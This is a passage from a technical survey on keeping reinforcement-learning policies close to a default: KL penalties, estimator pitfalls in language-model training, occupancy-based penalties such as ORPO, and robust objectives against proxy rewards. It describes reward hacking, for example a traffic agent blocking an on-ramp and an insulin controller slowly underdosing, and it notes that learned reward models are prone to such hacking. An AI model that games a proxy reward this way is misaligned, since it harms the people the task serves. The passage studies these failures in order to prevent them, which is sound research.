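| Entropy bonus, coefficient 1 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| KL penalty, coefficient 1 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| KL penalty, coefficient 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The entropy bonus makes the garbled reply as common as the clear one. Under the KL penalty, the clear reply stays nine times as likely as the garbled one at either coefficient, even though the reward doesn't depend on clarity. With no penalty, any split between the two correct replies is optimal, including always giving the garbled one.

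The drawback is that with a coefficient of 1, the model still gives the vague reply 77% of the time. A coefficient of 0.1 nearly eliminates the vague reply and gives a KL of 2.3. Smaller coefficients cannot raise the KL above this, because the default already gave correct replies a tenth of its probability and $\log 10=2.3$. However, the default's preferences decide between replies only when their rewards are equal or nearly equal. Because a reply's probability depends exponentially on its reward, mistakenly giving the garbled reply a reward of 6 would raise its probability to 78% even at a coefficient of 1.

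### Reward as evidence

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which a posterior probability is proportional to a prior times a likelihood. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the whole method should be understood this way. In their view, the default is the prior, $e^{r/\lambda}$ is the likelihood, and training approximates the posterior.

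Their example is a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. At a coefficient of 1, $\pi^*$ is exactly the original model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Halving the coefficient squares the likelihood, as if two independent judges had both approved the text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the coefficient similarly. Under a strong penalty, the evidence changes the prior only modestly, while under a very weak one, the model treats the evidence as certain.

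Korbak and colleagues use this to explain why language models need the penalty even when the reward is correct. Under reward alone, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. They call this *distribution collapse*, and point out that better exploration or a better reward wouldn't prevent it. Even if one poem were the best, a model that wrote only that poem would be a poor model of poetry. They cite work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code in which training on reward made text less fluent or more repetitive.

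The Bayesian view also separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. To stop a chatbot from swearing, a designer can define the target as the original model with every swearing response removed and the rest rescaled. Reinforcement learning is one way to approximate that target. Another is to sample from the original model and discard any response that contains a swear word.

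Korbak and colleagues conclude from this that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that reward maximisation degenerates without a KL term, while methods that minimise a divergence without doing reinforcement learning work well. The first claim is convincing for models that should produce varied text. The rest is partly a matter of description, since the equivalence holds in both directions and either description gives the same optimal policy. They also concede that their account doesn't help much in choosing the KL coefficient. A real reward model's score isn't the log-probability of anything, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much evidence one point of reward represents.

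O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, raise a different objection to the wider programme of treating reinforcement learning as inference. An agent that doesn't know its environment has to consider what its actions will teach it, and the popular version of the framework leaves this out. The objection matters more for a robot in an unfamiliar building than for a language model whose reward model can score any response.

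### Whether the default's probabilities contain its old goals

Supporters also say that the penalty keeps what the default already knows. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Policy Gradient*, give a condition under which this is exactly true. They split the penalty into two parts, an entropy bonus and an extra reward of $\lambda\log\pi_0(a\mid s)$. Now suppose the default is itself the best policy for some older reward $r_0$ plus an entropy bonus with the same coefficient. The soft Bellman equations then give

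$$\lambda\log\pi_0(a\mid s)=r_0(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V_0(s')]-V_0(s).$$

Over a whole trajectory, the $V_0$ terms cancel on average, except for the value of the starting state, which the policy can't affect. This leaves $r_0$, so the agent maximises the old reward plus the new one, even if nobody knows what the old reward was.

Real defaults rarely meet this condition. Wang and colleagues tested the idea on three simulated robots that could already run or hop. Under the new demands, the half cheetah had to keep one joint nearly straight, the hopper had to hop higher, and the four-legged ant had to move sideways. The table gives the sum of the old and new rewards, using the best checkpoints from five training runs.

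| Method | Half cheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, with no further training | 5,357 | 5,134 | 4,875 |
| New reward, no pull toward the default | −1,314 | 3,715 | 4,341 |
| New reward with KL penalty | 5,419 | 3,864 | 4,019 |
| New reward, the penalty's two parts weighted separately | 5,488 | 4,401 | 5,568 |
| Trained on both rewards directly | 5,556 | 5,143 | 6,185 |

The KL penalty worked on the half cheetah. On the other two robots, it did worse than the unchanged default policy, and the ant's reward on its original task fell from 4,581 to 369. The ant's results varied widely, so the small difference between its results with and without the penalty may be noise, but the drop on the original task is far too large to be noise.

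Wang and colleagues blame unmet assumptions, since the defaults were neither optimal nor of the required form. The defaults also used the same spread of actions in every state. Their log-probabilities therefore show which action is most likely, but not that a mistake is harmless in one state and causes a fall in another, and the penalty cannot preserve information that those probabilities lack.

### Fixed anchors and moving ones

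A language model's default policy usually stays fixed, whereas in trust region policy optimization and PPO the default is always the previous policy. In *On the Effect of Regularization in Policy Mirror Descent*, Kleuker, Plaat and Moerland (2025) place both kinds of penalty in one framework, *mirror descent*, which improves a policy in steps and penalizes each step according to its size. A penalty inside the reward changes which policy is best, while a penalty for moving away from the previous policy changes only the course of training. They cite a proof that, with exact value estimates and no penalty in the reward, training with any of a broad class of step penalties reaches the same optimum as training without one.

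In the three-reply example, suppose the coefficient stays at 1 and each round computes the best policy exactly, then makes it the new default. After $n$ rounds, the policy is proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{n\,r(a)}$, the same as after a single round with a coefficient of $1/n$. The probability of the vague reply falls from 90% to 77% after one round, 55% after two, and 0.04% after ten. Each round moves the policy by a KL of at most 0.12, but its KL from the original model reaches 2.3.

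In practice, the two penalties interact. Kleuker and colleagues ran more than 500,000 training runs in small environments and found that each penalty could partly replace the other, but that good performance depended on the precise combination. Galashov and colleagues warn against calling a KL-penalised reward a trust region, because a trust region must leave the optimum unchanged and a penalty in the reward does not guarantee that.

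A *reference reset* copies the current policy into the default periodically, rather than at every update. If training converges between resets, the calculation with the three replies applies directly, and ten stages weaken the penalty's total effect tenfold. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, cite Bartoldson and colleagues (2025) for the finding that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with and without the penalty. This is to be expected, since the penalty no longer counts earlier drift after each reset.

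The other compromise is a default that follows the policy gradually. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) uses an exponential moving average of the policy's weights as the default. TR-DPO and WARP (both 2024) had already tried such averages in training on human preferences. With the paper's recommended setting, the default's weights become 99% old default and 1% current policy every ten steps, so the default lags roughly a thousand steps behind the policy.

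Their equations also show that if the reward keeps pushing the weights in one direction, the gap between policy and default settles at a constant size. The policy then stops moving if the default is fixed, but if the default is a moving average, both keep moving at the same speed, so the moving average limits how fast the policy drifts but not how far.

The moving default improved task performance. On six mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 52.8% with it, against 50.3% for ordinary GRPO. On seven question sets that required a search engine, a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 31.2% to 34.8%. These figures don't show how far either model moved from its original behaviour. Zhang and Ba kept a small penalty throughout, because training collapsed without one when they updated all the weights.

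### What the code actually penalises

Two teams may both report a KL penalty with the same coefficient and still be training toward different policies. The exact divergence between two models' responses is out of reach, because there are far too many possible responses. Even the exact divergence at a single token requires both models' probabilities for the entire vocabulary, typically 130,000 to 260,000 tokens, at every position. Programs therefore estimate it from the tokens that the model happened to produce. Write $w=\pi_0(y)/\pi(y)$ for a sampled token $y$. The three usual estimators, known from a blog post by John Schulman, are:

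- $k_1=-\log w$, which is correct on average but noisy, and often negative for a single token.
- $k_2=\tfrac12(\log w)^2$, which is never negative but is wrong on average, though only slightly when the policies are close.
- $k_3=w-1-\log w$, which is correct on average, never negative and usually less noisy than $k_1$.

Although $k_3$ looks best on this list, training uses the estimator's gradient (the direction in which to change the weights), which can be incorrect even when the estimate is correct. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) traces the problem to the two ways a change in the weights affects the divergence. It changes the log-ratio at each token and also which tokens the model produces. Adding the estimate to the loss and differentiating it captures only the first effect, while subtracting the estimate from the reward captures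 only the second.

Shah and colleagues compared four combinations on two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on mathematics problems, using coefficients from 0.05 to 1. The middle column below gives the average update for a single token.

| Estimator and placement | What the update reduces | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, as intended | Stable |
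| $k_1$ in the loss | Nothing | Unstable in several runs |
| $k_3$ in the loss | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ | Stable |
| $k_3$ in the reward | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ | Partial or complete collapse |

The second row is zero because the gradient of $k_1$ is $\nabla\log\pi(y)$, whose average is $\sum_y\nabla\pi(y)$, and probabilities always sum to one. An engineer who makes this mistake adds noise to training and gets no penalty, whatever the coefficient.

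The failure in the last row is worse. Suppose the default gives a token 10% and the trained policy has let it fall to 1%, so that $w=10$. The penalty should make this token more likely. Subtracting $k_1$ from the reward does so, because $k_1$ is −2.3 and the token earns a bonus. But $k_3$ is +6.7, so subtracting it penalises the model for producing the token and makes the token rarer still.

Tang and Munos show that putting $k_2$ in the loss gives the correct gradient for a single token, even though its value is wrong. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that $k_2$ was the only one of the three to train stably in diffusion language models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right.

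The third row matters most, because GRPO normally puts $k_3$ in the loss and is very widely used. The intended divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, usually goes by the name *reverse* KL, and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ is *forward* KL (Tang and Munos call the second one reverse). Under a forward penalty, the best policy in a single state is

$$\pi(a)=\frac{\lambda\,\pi_0(a)}{c-r(a)},$$

where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The exponential is gone, and the Bayesian reading with it. For the three replies at a coefficient of 1, this gives 0.68, 0.28 and 0.03, not far from the reverse penalty's 0.77, 0.21 and 0.02. At a coefficient of 0.1, the two come apart. The forward penalty leaves the vague reply at 9%, whereas the reverse penalty cuts it to 0.04%. Forward KL averages over the default's choices, so it becomes very large if the policy abandons anything that the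 default does often.

In experiments, too, the direction matters little near the default. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, using either $k_3$ in the loss or the correct gradient, and got nearly the same reward for the same KL. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model whose policy was far from its own at the start. The correct gradient steadily reduced the intended divergence, while $k_3$ made little progress.

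Further from the default, it is less clear which direction is better. Shah and colleagues found that $k_1$ in the reward consistently outperformed $k_3$ in the loss. At a coefficient of 0.05, the relative gains were 6% on mathematics and 19% on science subjects outside the training data for one model, and 16% and 4% for the other. Zhang and Ba found that the opposite direction did better. They computed the divergence exactly for the 32 most likely tokens and sampled the rest, which gives correct gradients for either direction. On the search tasks, forward KL averaged 42.3% and reverse KL 36.4%. Reverse KL matched forward KL only when they added a term that, much like an entropy bonus, moves probability toward less likely tokens.

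These results are compatible, because the comparison by Shah and colleagues changes two things at once. Putting the penalty in the reward also makes each token answerable for the divergence of all the tokens after it:

$$\text{in the loss: }\ \sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_0(y_t)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t),\qquad \text{in the reward: }\ \sum_t\Big(\sum_{s\ge t}\log\frac{\pi(y_s)}{\pi_0(y_s)}\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y_t).$$

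Each probability depends on the preceding text, and the first sum uses the correct reverse gradient. A penalty in the loss keeps the model near the default in whatever text it is continuing, while a penalty in the reward also leads it to avoid openings after which it would have to depart from the default. Only the penalty in the reward gives the gradient of the KL divergence between whole responses, and that is the divergence the formula for $\pi^*$ assumes. An entropy bonus can likewise go in either the loss or the reward.

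Zhang and Ba nevertheless recommend the token-by-token version for long reasoning and tool use. They cite search tasks on which WARP, which has a moving default and a whole-response penalty, scored 10.6%, compared with 31.2% for ordinary GRPO. But WARP and GRPO are different algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. If the penalty does make a difference, noise is a plausible reason, since the sum over later tokens grows with the length of the response. Shah and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens in their main experiments, where this would hurt less. In the imitation test by Tang and Munos, the whole-response gradient beat the best token-by-token version, and methods that reduce its noise widened the lead.

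One repair, used in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), combines the value of $k_3$ with the gradient of $k_2$. Another, from *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025), lowers the noise by averaging exactly over the next token at each position instead of using only the sampled one. Both still need care when the responses come from an older copy of the policy, as they do in most large training runs, which generate text and update weights in parallel. Every sampled estimator is then biased unless the program reweights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. An imperfect penalty can still help. When Shah and colleagues trained on responses from policies 5 to 20 updates old, runs with no penalty became unstable, while $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss both kept training stable.

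## Staying among the states the default visits: visitation penalties

An insulin controller that tries to save money can give slightly less insulin than the default policy at each step. No single dose looks unusual, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues observed this in their simulated patients. They argue that a penalty should act on the states the agent reaches, because the harm occurs there. Their objective is

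$$\text{maximise}\quad J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_0})},$$

where $\tilde R$ is the proxy reward and $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\pi_0}$ are the trained and default policies' visitation distributions over state-action pairs. They also prove that action penalties cannot offer the same guarantee in general, although the two kinds of penalty coincide for a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt.

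Matching visits is an older idea. Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains an agent to copy an expert. A second network, the *discriminator*, learns to distinguish the agent's state-action pairs from the expert's, and the agent earns reward for pairs that look like the expert's. Kang and colleagues (2018) added a task reward so that human demonstrations could guide exploration.

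The DICE methods (short for "distribution correction estimation"), which began with DualDICE in 2019, use a fixed dataset to estimate how much more or less often a new policy would visit each state-action pair than the policy that produced the data. They can do this without running the new policy because the visits entering a state must balance the visits leaving it. Several also penalise policies whose visits stray too far from the data. GAIL deals with a missing reward and DICE with limited data, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues use a visitation penalty to guard against a wrong reward.

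### Proxies that are right where the default goes

No penalty can turn a proxy into useful guidance if the proxy has nothing to do with the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore assume that the two rewards correlate over the default policy's visits. To define this, they standardise both rewards:

$$Z=\frac{R-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R},\qquad \tilde Z=\frac{\tilde R-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}},$$

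where $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ are the rewards' standard deviations over those visits. The proxy is *$r$-correlated* if the average of $Z\tilde Z$ over the default's visits equals $r$, and $r$ is positive.

Earlier definitions of a good proxy were stricter. Skalse and colleagues (2022) looked for proxies that no amount of optimisation could exploit, and found that essentially only rescaled copies of the true reward qualify. Other researchers assumed that the proxy is wrong by at most a fixed amount everywhere. The blocked on-ramp violates that assumption, since the waiting drivers' commutes grow without limit while average speed stays high. A definition based on correlation over the states the default visits allows any error in states it never visits.

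The assumption also suits rewards learned from data. If a learned reward's mean squared error over the default's visits is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the true reward's variance, then the correlation $r$ is at least $1-\epsilon$, so an error of 10% of the variance guarantees $r \geq 0.9$. Developers usually train a reward model on outputs from the default policy, so the model is most likely to be accurate where the definition requires it.

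### The guarantee and its proof

Let $g$ be a policy's gain in true reward over the default, in units of $\sigma_R$, and let $m$ be its gain in proxy reward, in units of $\sigma_{\tilde R}$. Let $\chi^2$ be the chi-squared divergence of its visits from the default's. The central result of Laidlaw and colleagues, Theorem 5.1, applies to any policy that visits only state-action pairs the default also visits:

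$$g\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(m-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The left side is the improvement in true reward, which nobody can observe during training. The right side contains the improvement in proxy reward and the change in visits, both of which the designer can estimate, along with the correlation. The proof is short:

1. A policy's return is its average reward over its own visits. The average of $\tilde Z$ over the trained policy's visits is therefore $m$, and the average of $Z$ is $g$.
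2. Let $e=\tilde Z-rZ$, the part of the proxy that the true reward does not predict. Over the default's visits, $e$ has mean zero and variance $1+r^2-2r\cdot r=1-r^2$.
3. Because the default's average of $e$ is zero, the trained policy's average is $\sum e\,(\mu_\pi-\mu_{\pi_0})$. Write each term as the product of $\sqrt{\mu_{\pi_0}}\,e$ and $(\mu_\pi-\mu_{\pi_0})/\sqrt{\mu_{\pi_0}}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most the square root of the product of two sums of squares. One of these is the variance $1-r^2$, and the other is the chi-squared divergence.
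4. The proxy gain minus $r$ times the true gain is therefore at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Rearranging gives the theorem.

A policy can raise its proxy reward by earning more true reward or by moving to states where the proxy overestimates it. The square-root term limits how much of the gain can come from overestimates. This limit depends on the size of the proxy's errors and how far the policy's state visits have moved from the default's.

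In a simplified version of the traffic task, the agent can choose any mix of three situations. Slow traffic has a proxy and true reward of 0, and free-flowing traffic has 1 for both. A blocked ramp has a proxy reward of 2 but a true reward of −2. Of the default's visits, 49.5% are to slow traffic, 49.5% to free-flowing traffic and 1% to a blocked ramp, so the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.73.

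| Slow / free-flowing / blocked | Change in proxy | Chi-squared | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 89% / 1% | +0.40 | 0.63 | at least +0.17 | +0.40 |
| 0% / 95% / 5% | +0.54 | 1.07 | at least +0.24 | +0.38 |
| 25% / 25% / 50% | +0.74 | 24.3 | at least −1.50 | −1.23 |
| 0% / 0% / 100% | +1.49 | 99 | at least −3.02 | −2.48 |

Without a penalty, the agent blocks the ramp all the time. With the recommended penalty, its best policy is very close to the one in the second row. That policy blocks the ramp about five times as often as the default, but it also eliminates slow traffic and earns nearly twice the default's true reward.

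### What the coefficient does

Multiplying the theorem's right side by constants gives the penalised objective, with the coefficient

$$\lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

In units of $\sigma_{\tilde R}$, the coefficient is 0.95 at a correlation of 0.3, 0.87 at 0.5, 0.44 at 0.9 and 0.14 at 0.99, so it can be small only if the correlation is very high. A coefficient of $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ or more keeps the agent at the default because, by the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument, the proxy gain can never exceed $\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

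The default policy has a guaranteed change of zero, so the policy that maximises the guarantee has a guaranteed change of at least zero. It therefore can't earn less true reward than the default, which rules out reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. This holds only if the designer's value of $r$ is no higher than the true value. If it is lower, the guarantee still holds, but the penalty is heavier than necessary.

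Because of the square root, the penalty doubles when a shift in visits doubles, just as the proxy gain does. The coefficient therefore determines which shifts are worthwhile, and the agent continues in a worthwhile direction until something else stops it. In the traffic example, it stops because no slow traffic is left to eliminate. A penalty on chi-squared itself would grow with the square of the shift, so the coefficient would also control how far the agent went.

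The factor $1/r$ seems to imply that a worse proxy guarantees a larger improvement. It doesn't, because the proxy gain is itself limited. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the guaranteed improvement is at most

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

For the same shift in visits, this ceiling is about 0.05 at a correlation of 0.1 and 0.63 at 0.9, in units of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. (Their text describes the bound as decreasing in $r$, but the formula shows that the ceiling rises.)

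### Improvements that the theorem cannot certify

Chi-squared is infinite for any policy that visits a state-action pair the default never visits, so the guarantee doesn't cover improvements that require such visits. A traffic controller that finds a safe merging manoeuvre no human driver uses gets the same infinite penalty as one that finds a new way to block the ramp. This is because the guarantee assumes a correlation over the default's visits, which gives no information about rewards elsewhere.

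Laidlaw and colleagues prove in Lemma A.3 that for every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, there is a task in which no policy has a positive guarantee, even though some policy improves both rewards using only familiar state-action pairs. In their construction for a correlation of 0.5, something the agent can't influence, such as rain, happens in one third of cases. In the rest, the agent chooses between a good and a bad action, and the default chooses each half the time.

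| Case | True reward | Proxy reward | Default's share | Best policy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good action | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Bad action | −1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Rain | 0 | −1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Always choosing the good action raises the true reward by 0.67 and the proxy by 0.33. But the recommended penalty for this change is 0.58, more than the proxy gain, so the agent scores higher by staying with the default. Partial changes also lower its score, since the gain and the penalty shrink in proportion.

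The part of the proxy unrelated to the true reward is the same for both actions and depends only on whether it rains. The agent can't affect the rain, so it can't exploit this error. The theorem uses a single number for the proxy's overall error, so it doesn't distinguish harmless errors from exploitable ones.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for every such correlation, there is a task in which the guarantee is positive and the policy that maximizes it is optimal for the true reward. They found no general condition that determines which case a task falls into. They suggest checking during training whether the right side of the theorem rises above zero. If it does, and the estimates of $r$ and chi-squared are accurate, the true reward has improved.

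### Comparing states alone

The penalty can also compare how often the two policies visit each state, regardless of their actions there. The theorem still holds if both the proxy and the true reward depend only on the state, and the proof is the same with sums over states. If a designer cares only about glucose levels, a controller can change its doses freely as long as glucose stays where the default usually keeps it. The guarantee is at least as strong as with state-action pairs, because ignoring actions never increases the chi-squared divergence.

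If the reward depends on the action, for example because it includes the price of a dose, the designer needs the state-action version of the penalty. Two policies might spend equal time at every glucose level and still use very different amounts of insulin, and a penalty on states alone would not distinguish them.

State comparisons are also useful when the default's actions are missing from the data or no longer have the same effects. In *Policy Regularization on Globally Accessible States in Cross-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, Xue, Feng and colleagues (2025) train agents on data from several versions of an environment. They limit the distance between the agent's state visits and an expert's, because the states an expert seeks often stay the same across versions even when reaching them takes different actions.

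However, some of the expert's states may become unreachable. Xue and colleagues describe, for example, a car that drives quickly through intersections in light traffic. In dense traffic, no policy can drive both quickly and safely, so the light-traffic data would mislead the agent. They therefore compare the agent only with the expert's visits to states that some policy can reach in every version of the environment. They want the agent to learn efficiently from an expert, but the same problem can affect a safety penalty. If a patient's diet changes, a controller's old visitation distribution may include glucose levels that no dosing policy can now produce.

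### How ORPO works

The two policies' networks do not provide the visit frequencies that this penalty needs, so Laidlaw and colleagues borrow GAIL's discriminator to compare them. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and the default policy, and collect the same number of trajectories from each.
2. Train a discriminator to tell which policy produced each state-action pair. With a logistic loss, the ideal output is $\hat d(s,a)=\log\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)}$. For example, if a pair makes up 2% of the current policy's visits and 0.5% of the default's, the ideal discriminator attributes it to the current policy with odds of 4 to 1, and $\hat d=\log 4$.
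3. Estimate chi-squared as the average of $e^{\hat d}-1$ over the current policy's visits.
4. Replace each reward in the current policy's trajectories with
$$R'(s,a)=\tilde R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\widehat{\chi^2}}}\left(e^{\hat d(s,a)}-1\right).$$
5. Update the policy on these rewards with PPO.

The formula in step 4 comes from differentiating the penalty. Increasing the share of visits to one pair raises $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ at a rate equal to the pair's visit ratio, $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_0}$, divided by $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. If the estimated chi-squared is 1, a pair that the current policy visits four times as often as the default does incurs a penalty of $3\lambda$, and one that it visits a hundred times as often incurs $99\lambda$. Pairs that it visits less often than the default does receive a small bonus.

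The same algorithm can penalise the KL divergence between visitation distributions by subtracting $\lambda\hat d$ instead. The two penalties would then be only $1.4\lambda$ and $4.6\lambda$.

As with a KL penalty in the reward, the return for each action also includes the penalties that follow it. ORPO can therefore discourage the slightly low insulin doses from the start, before the patient's glucose has moved far.

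Laidlaw and colleagues needed two adjustments to keep training stable. The exponential can turn a modest error in $\hat d$ into a very large penalty, so they clip the penalty term to a fixed range. Without clipping, numerical errors stopped training. They also discard the most extreme 1% of values at each end when they estimate chi-squared. This tends to make the estimate too low, which increases the penalty because the estimate is in the denominator.

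Clipping, however, puts only a finite penalty on entering a state that the default never visits, whereas the theorem requires an infinite one. Making the clipping range ten times wider or narrower changed the results little. The order of the steps mattered more in one task, a simulation of pandemic lockdowns, where training the discriminator after the policy made the results vary much more from run to run.

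### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same assumption but use it differently. They consider every reward function that has correlation $r$ with the proxy over the default's visits, and look for the policy that does best if the true reward is the worst of them:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{R\,\in\,\mathcal R_r} J(\pi,R).$$

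Here $\mathcal R_r$ is the set of such rewards, all with the same mean and variance over the default's visits. For a policy with proxy gain $m$, the worst possible true gain, in standard deviations, is then

$$r\,m-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_0})-m^2}.$$

The formula has a geometric explanation. Every reward in the set, once standardised, is $r$ times the standardised proxy plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times something uncorrelated with it. The proxy part contributes $rm$ to the gain. In the worst case, the uncorrelated part is lowest where visits have increased most beyond what the proxy explains. The whole shift in visits has length $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ and its component along the proxy has length $m$, so by Pythagoras the remainder has length $\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}$. Liu and colleagues derive the result with Lagrange multipliers, then use the geometry to prove that no other reward in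 the set is worse.

ORPO penalises the whole shift in visits, while the new objective penalises only the part that the proxy does not account for. Its guarantee is as high as the assumption allows, because the formula is the exact minimum over all the rewards in the set. In the traffic example, the guaranteed gain for the policy that blocks the ramp 5% of the time rises from 0.24 to 0.38, its true gain. The match is exact because only two reward functions satisfy the constraints when there are three situations, and the true one is the worse of the two for this policy. The best policy under the new objective blocks the ramp 4% of the time instead of 5%, and its true gain is 0.41.

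Liu and colleagues describe ORPO's guarantee against the worst-case reward as weak. It is looser than theirs, but it also holds for every reward with correlation $r$. Algebra shows that both guarantees are positive under exactly the same condition, $m>\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. The new objective is better at choosing among the policies that ORPO's theorem already certifies as improvements, but it doesn't certify any others. In the example with rain, it too selects the default.

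They also offer a version for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, with no negative weights. This removes many implausible rewards from the set, and the designer can see from the worst-case weights which features the policy might be exploiting. The method requires the default's visits to vary enough to distinguish the features, and someone has to choose those features, which Liu and colleagues found difficult for glucose control without medical expertise.

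Both methods need a value for $r$, and there is no established way to choose one. Designers could ask experts to score a sample of the default's behaviour and compare the scores with the proxy, but a small sample would give only a rough estimate. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of coefficients and reported the best results by true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that a designer who cannot observe the true reward cannot do this.

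Liu and colleagues instead tried values of $r$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. This avoids using the true reward, but the comparison is partly circular because the worst case depends on $r$. They acknowledge that it is unclear which worst case is meaningful when the real correlation is unknown.

### Estimating visits in a large state space

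A program can count visits to each state in a small gridworld, but in continuous tasks the agent almost never encounters exactly the same state twice, so counting is useless. The discriminator has to generalise from similar states, and which states it treats as similar depends on its architecture and training. The penalty may therefore miss a dangerous state if the network represents it much like an ordinary one.

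Laidlaw and colleagues checked their discriminator on the glucose task and found that its output closely matched the correct log-ratios. But Liu and colleagues found that with the same code on the traffic task, the discriminator's loss stayed at about 1.4 throughout training. This is the loss from guessing at random ($2\log 2=1.39$), and it corresponds to a visit ratio of 1 everywhere, which makes the penalty zero.

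Liu and colleagues attribute the flat loss to an undertrained discriminator, though the loss could also be flat because the two policies visit the same states, in which case no discriminator could tell them apart. When they trained the discriminator much longer, with 200 passes over each batch, its loss in their own runs fell below 0.2. They also retrained ORPO with the longer schedule, and the resulting policies spent much less time in state-action pairs that the default never visits, which supports their diagnosis. The low loss alone is weaker evidence, since a network trained on the same batch 200 times may partly memorise it.

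Longer training helped on some tasks, but on the glucose and pandemic tasks it slowed learning and barely reduced the loss, so Liu and colleagues stopped after 20 and 15 passes respectively. On those two tasks, their discriminators detected no state-action pairs that the default hadn't visited. They caution that the networks may have failed to recognise rare events.

The max-min objective also requires an estimate of the square of the average proxy gain. Squaring a noisy average gives too high a value on average, so Liu and colleagues multiply the averages of two independent batches. Both methods also have to run the default policy to collect data, which an action penalty does not require.

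Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the average error in the estimated visit ratios shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of samples, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. This average weights each state by how often the default visits it, so rarely visited states hardly count, even though a reward-hacking policy may spend most of its time in them. If a state accounts for one in a million of the default's visits, a batch of 40,000 independent samples has a 96% chance of missing it. The discriminator then has no direct evidence to distinguish that state from one the default never visits.

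## Training without an anchor

A designer can avoid all these estimation problems by setting the penalty coefficient to zero. From 2025 on, many teams did this when they trained language models to reason through mathematics and programming problems. For these problems, a program can compare the final answer with a known solution or run the code on tests, so the reward doesn't depend on a learned model of human judgement.

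### The case for dropping the penalty

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter base model, which had only learned to predict text, to solve competition problems through long written reasoning. They removed the KL term from GRPO because they think it belongs to training on human preferences, where the model should improve while staying close to its starting point. They consider it unnecessary for long reasoning, since learning to reason this way moves the model far from that point. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. They chose this over a learned reward model, which is prone to reward hacking.

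*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues for dropping the KL penalty from its algorithm, Dr. GRPO. The penalty keeps the policy near the default, where a learned reward model is most accurate, but a rule that compares an answer with the correct one is just as accurate far from the default. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the frozen copy of the model requires. Small teams may drop the penalty for this reason alone. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, drops it because the model and its frozen copy didn't fit together in the memory of two H100 processors.

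A third argument is that the penalty limits exploration. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that reverse KL confines the model to reasoning that the default already produces, which limits its performance. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each response's default probability by a factor, so a response with zero probability stays at zero. But a language model gives almost every response some probability, and how far a rare one can rise depends on the penalty's coefficient. The paper proposes a forward KL penalty with a modified default, so it doesn't argue for removing the penalty altogether.

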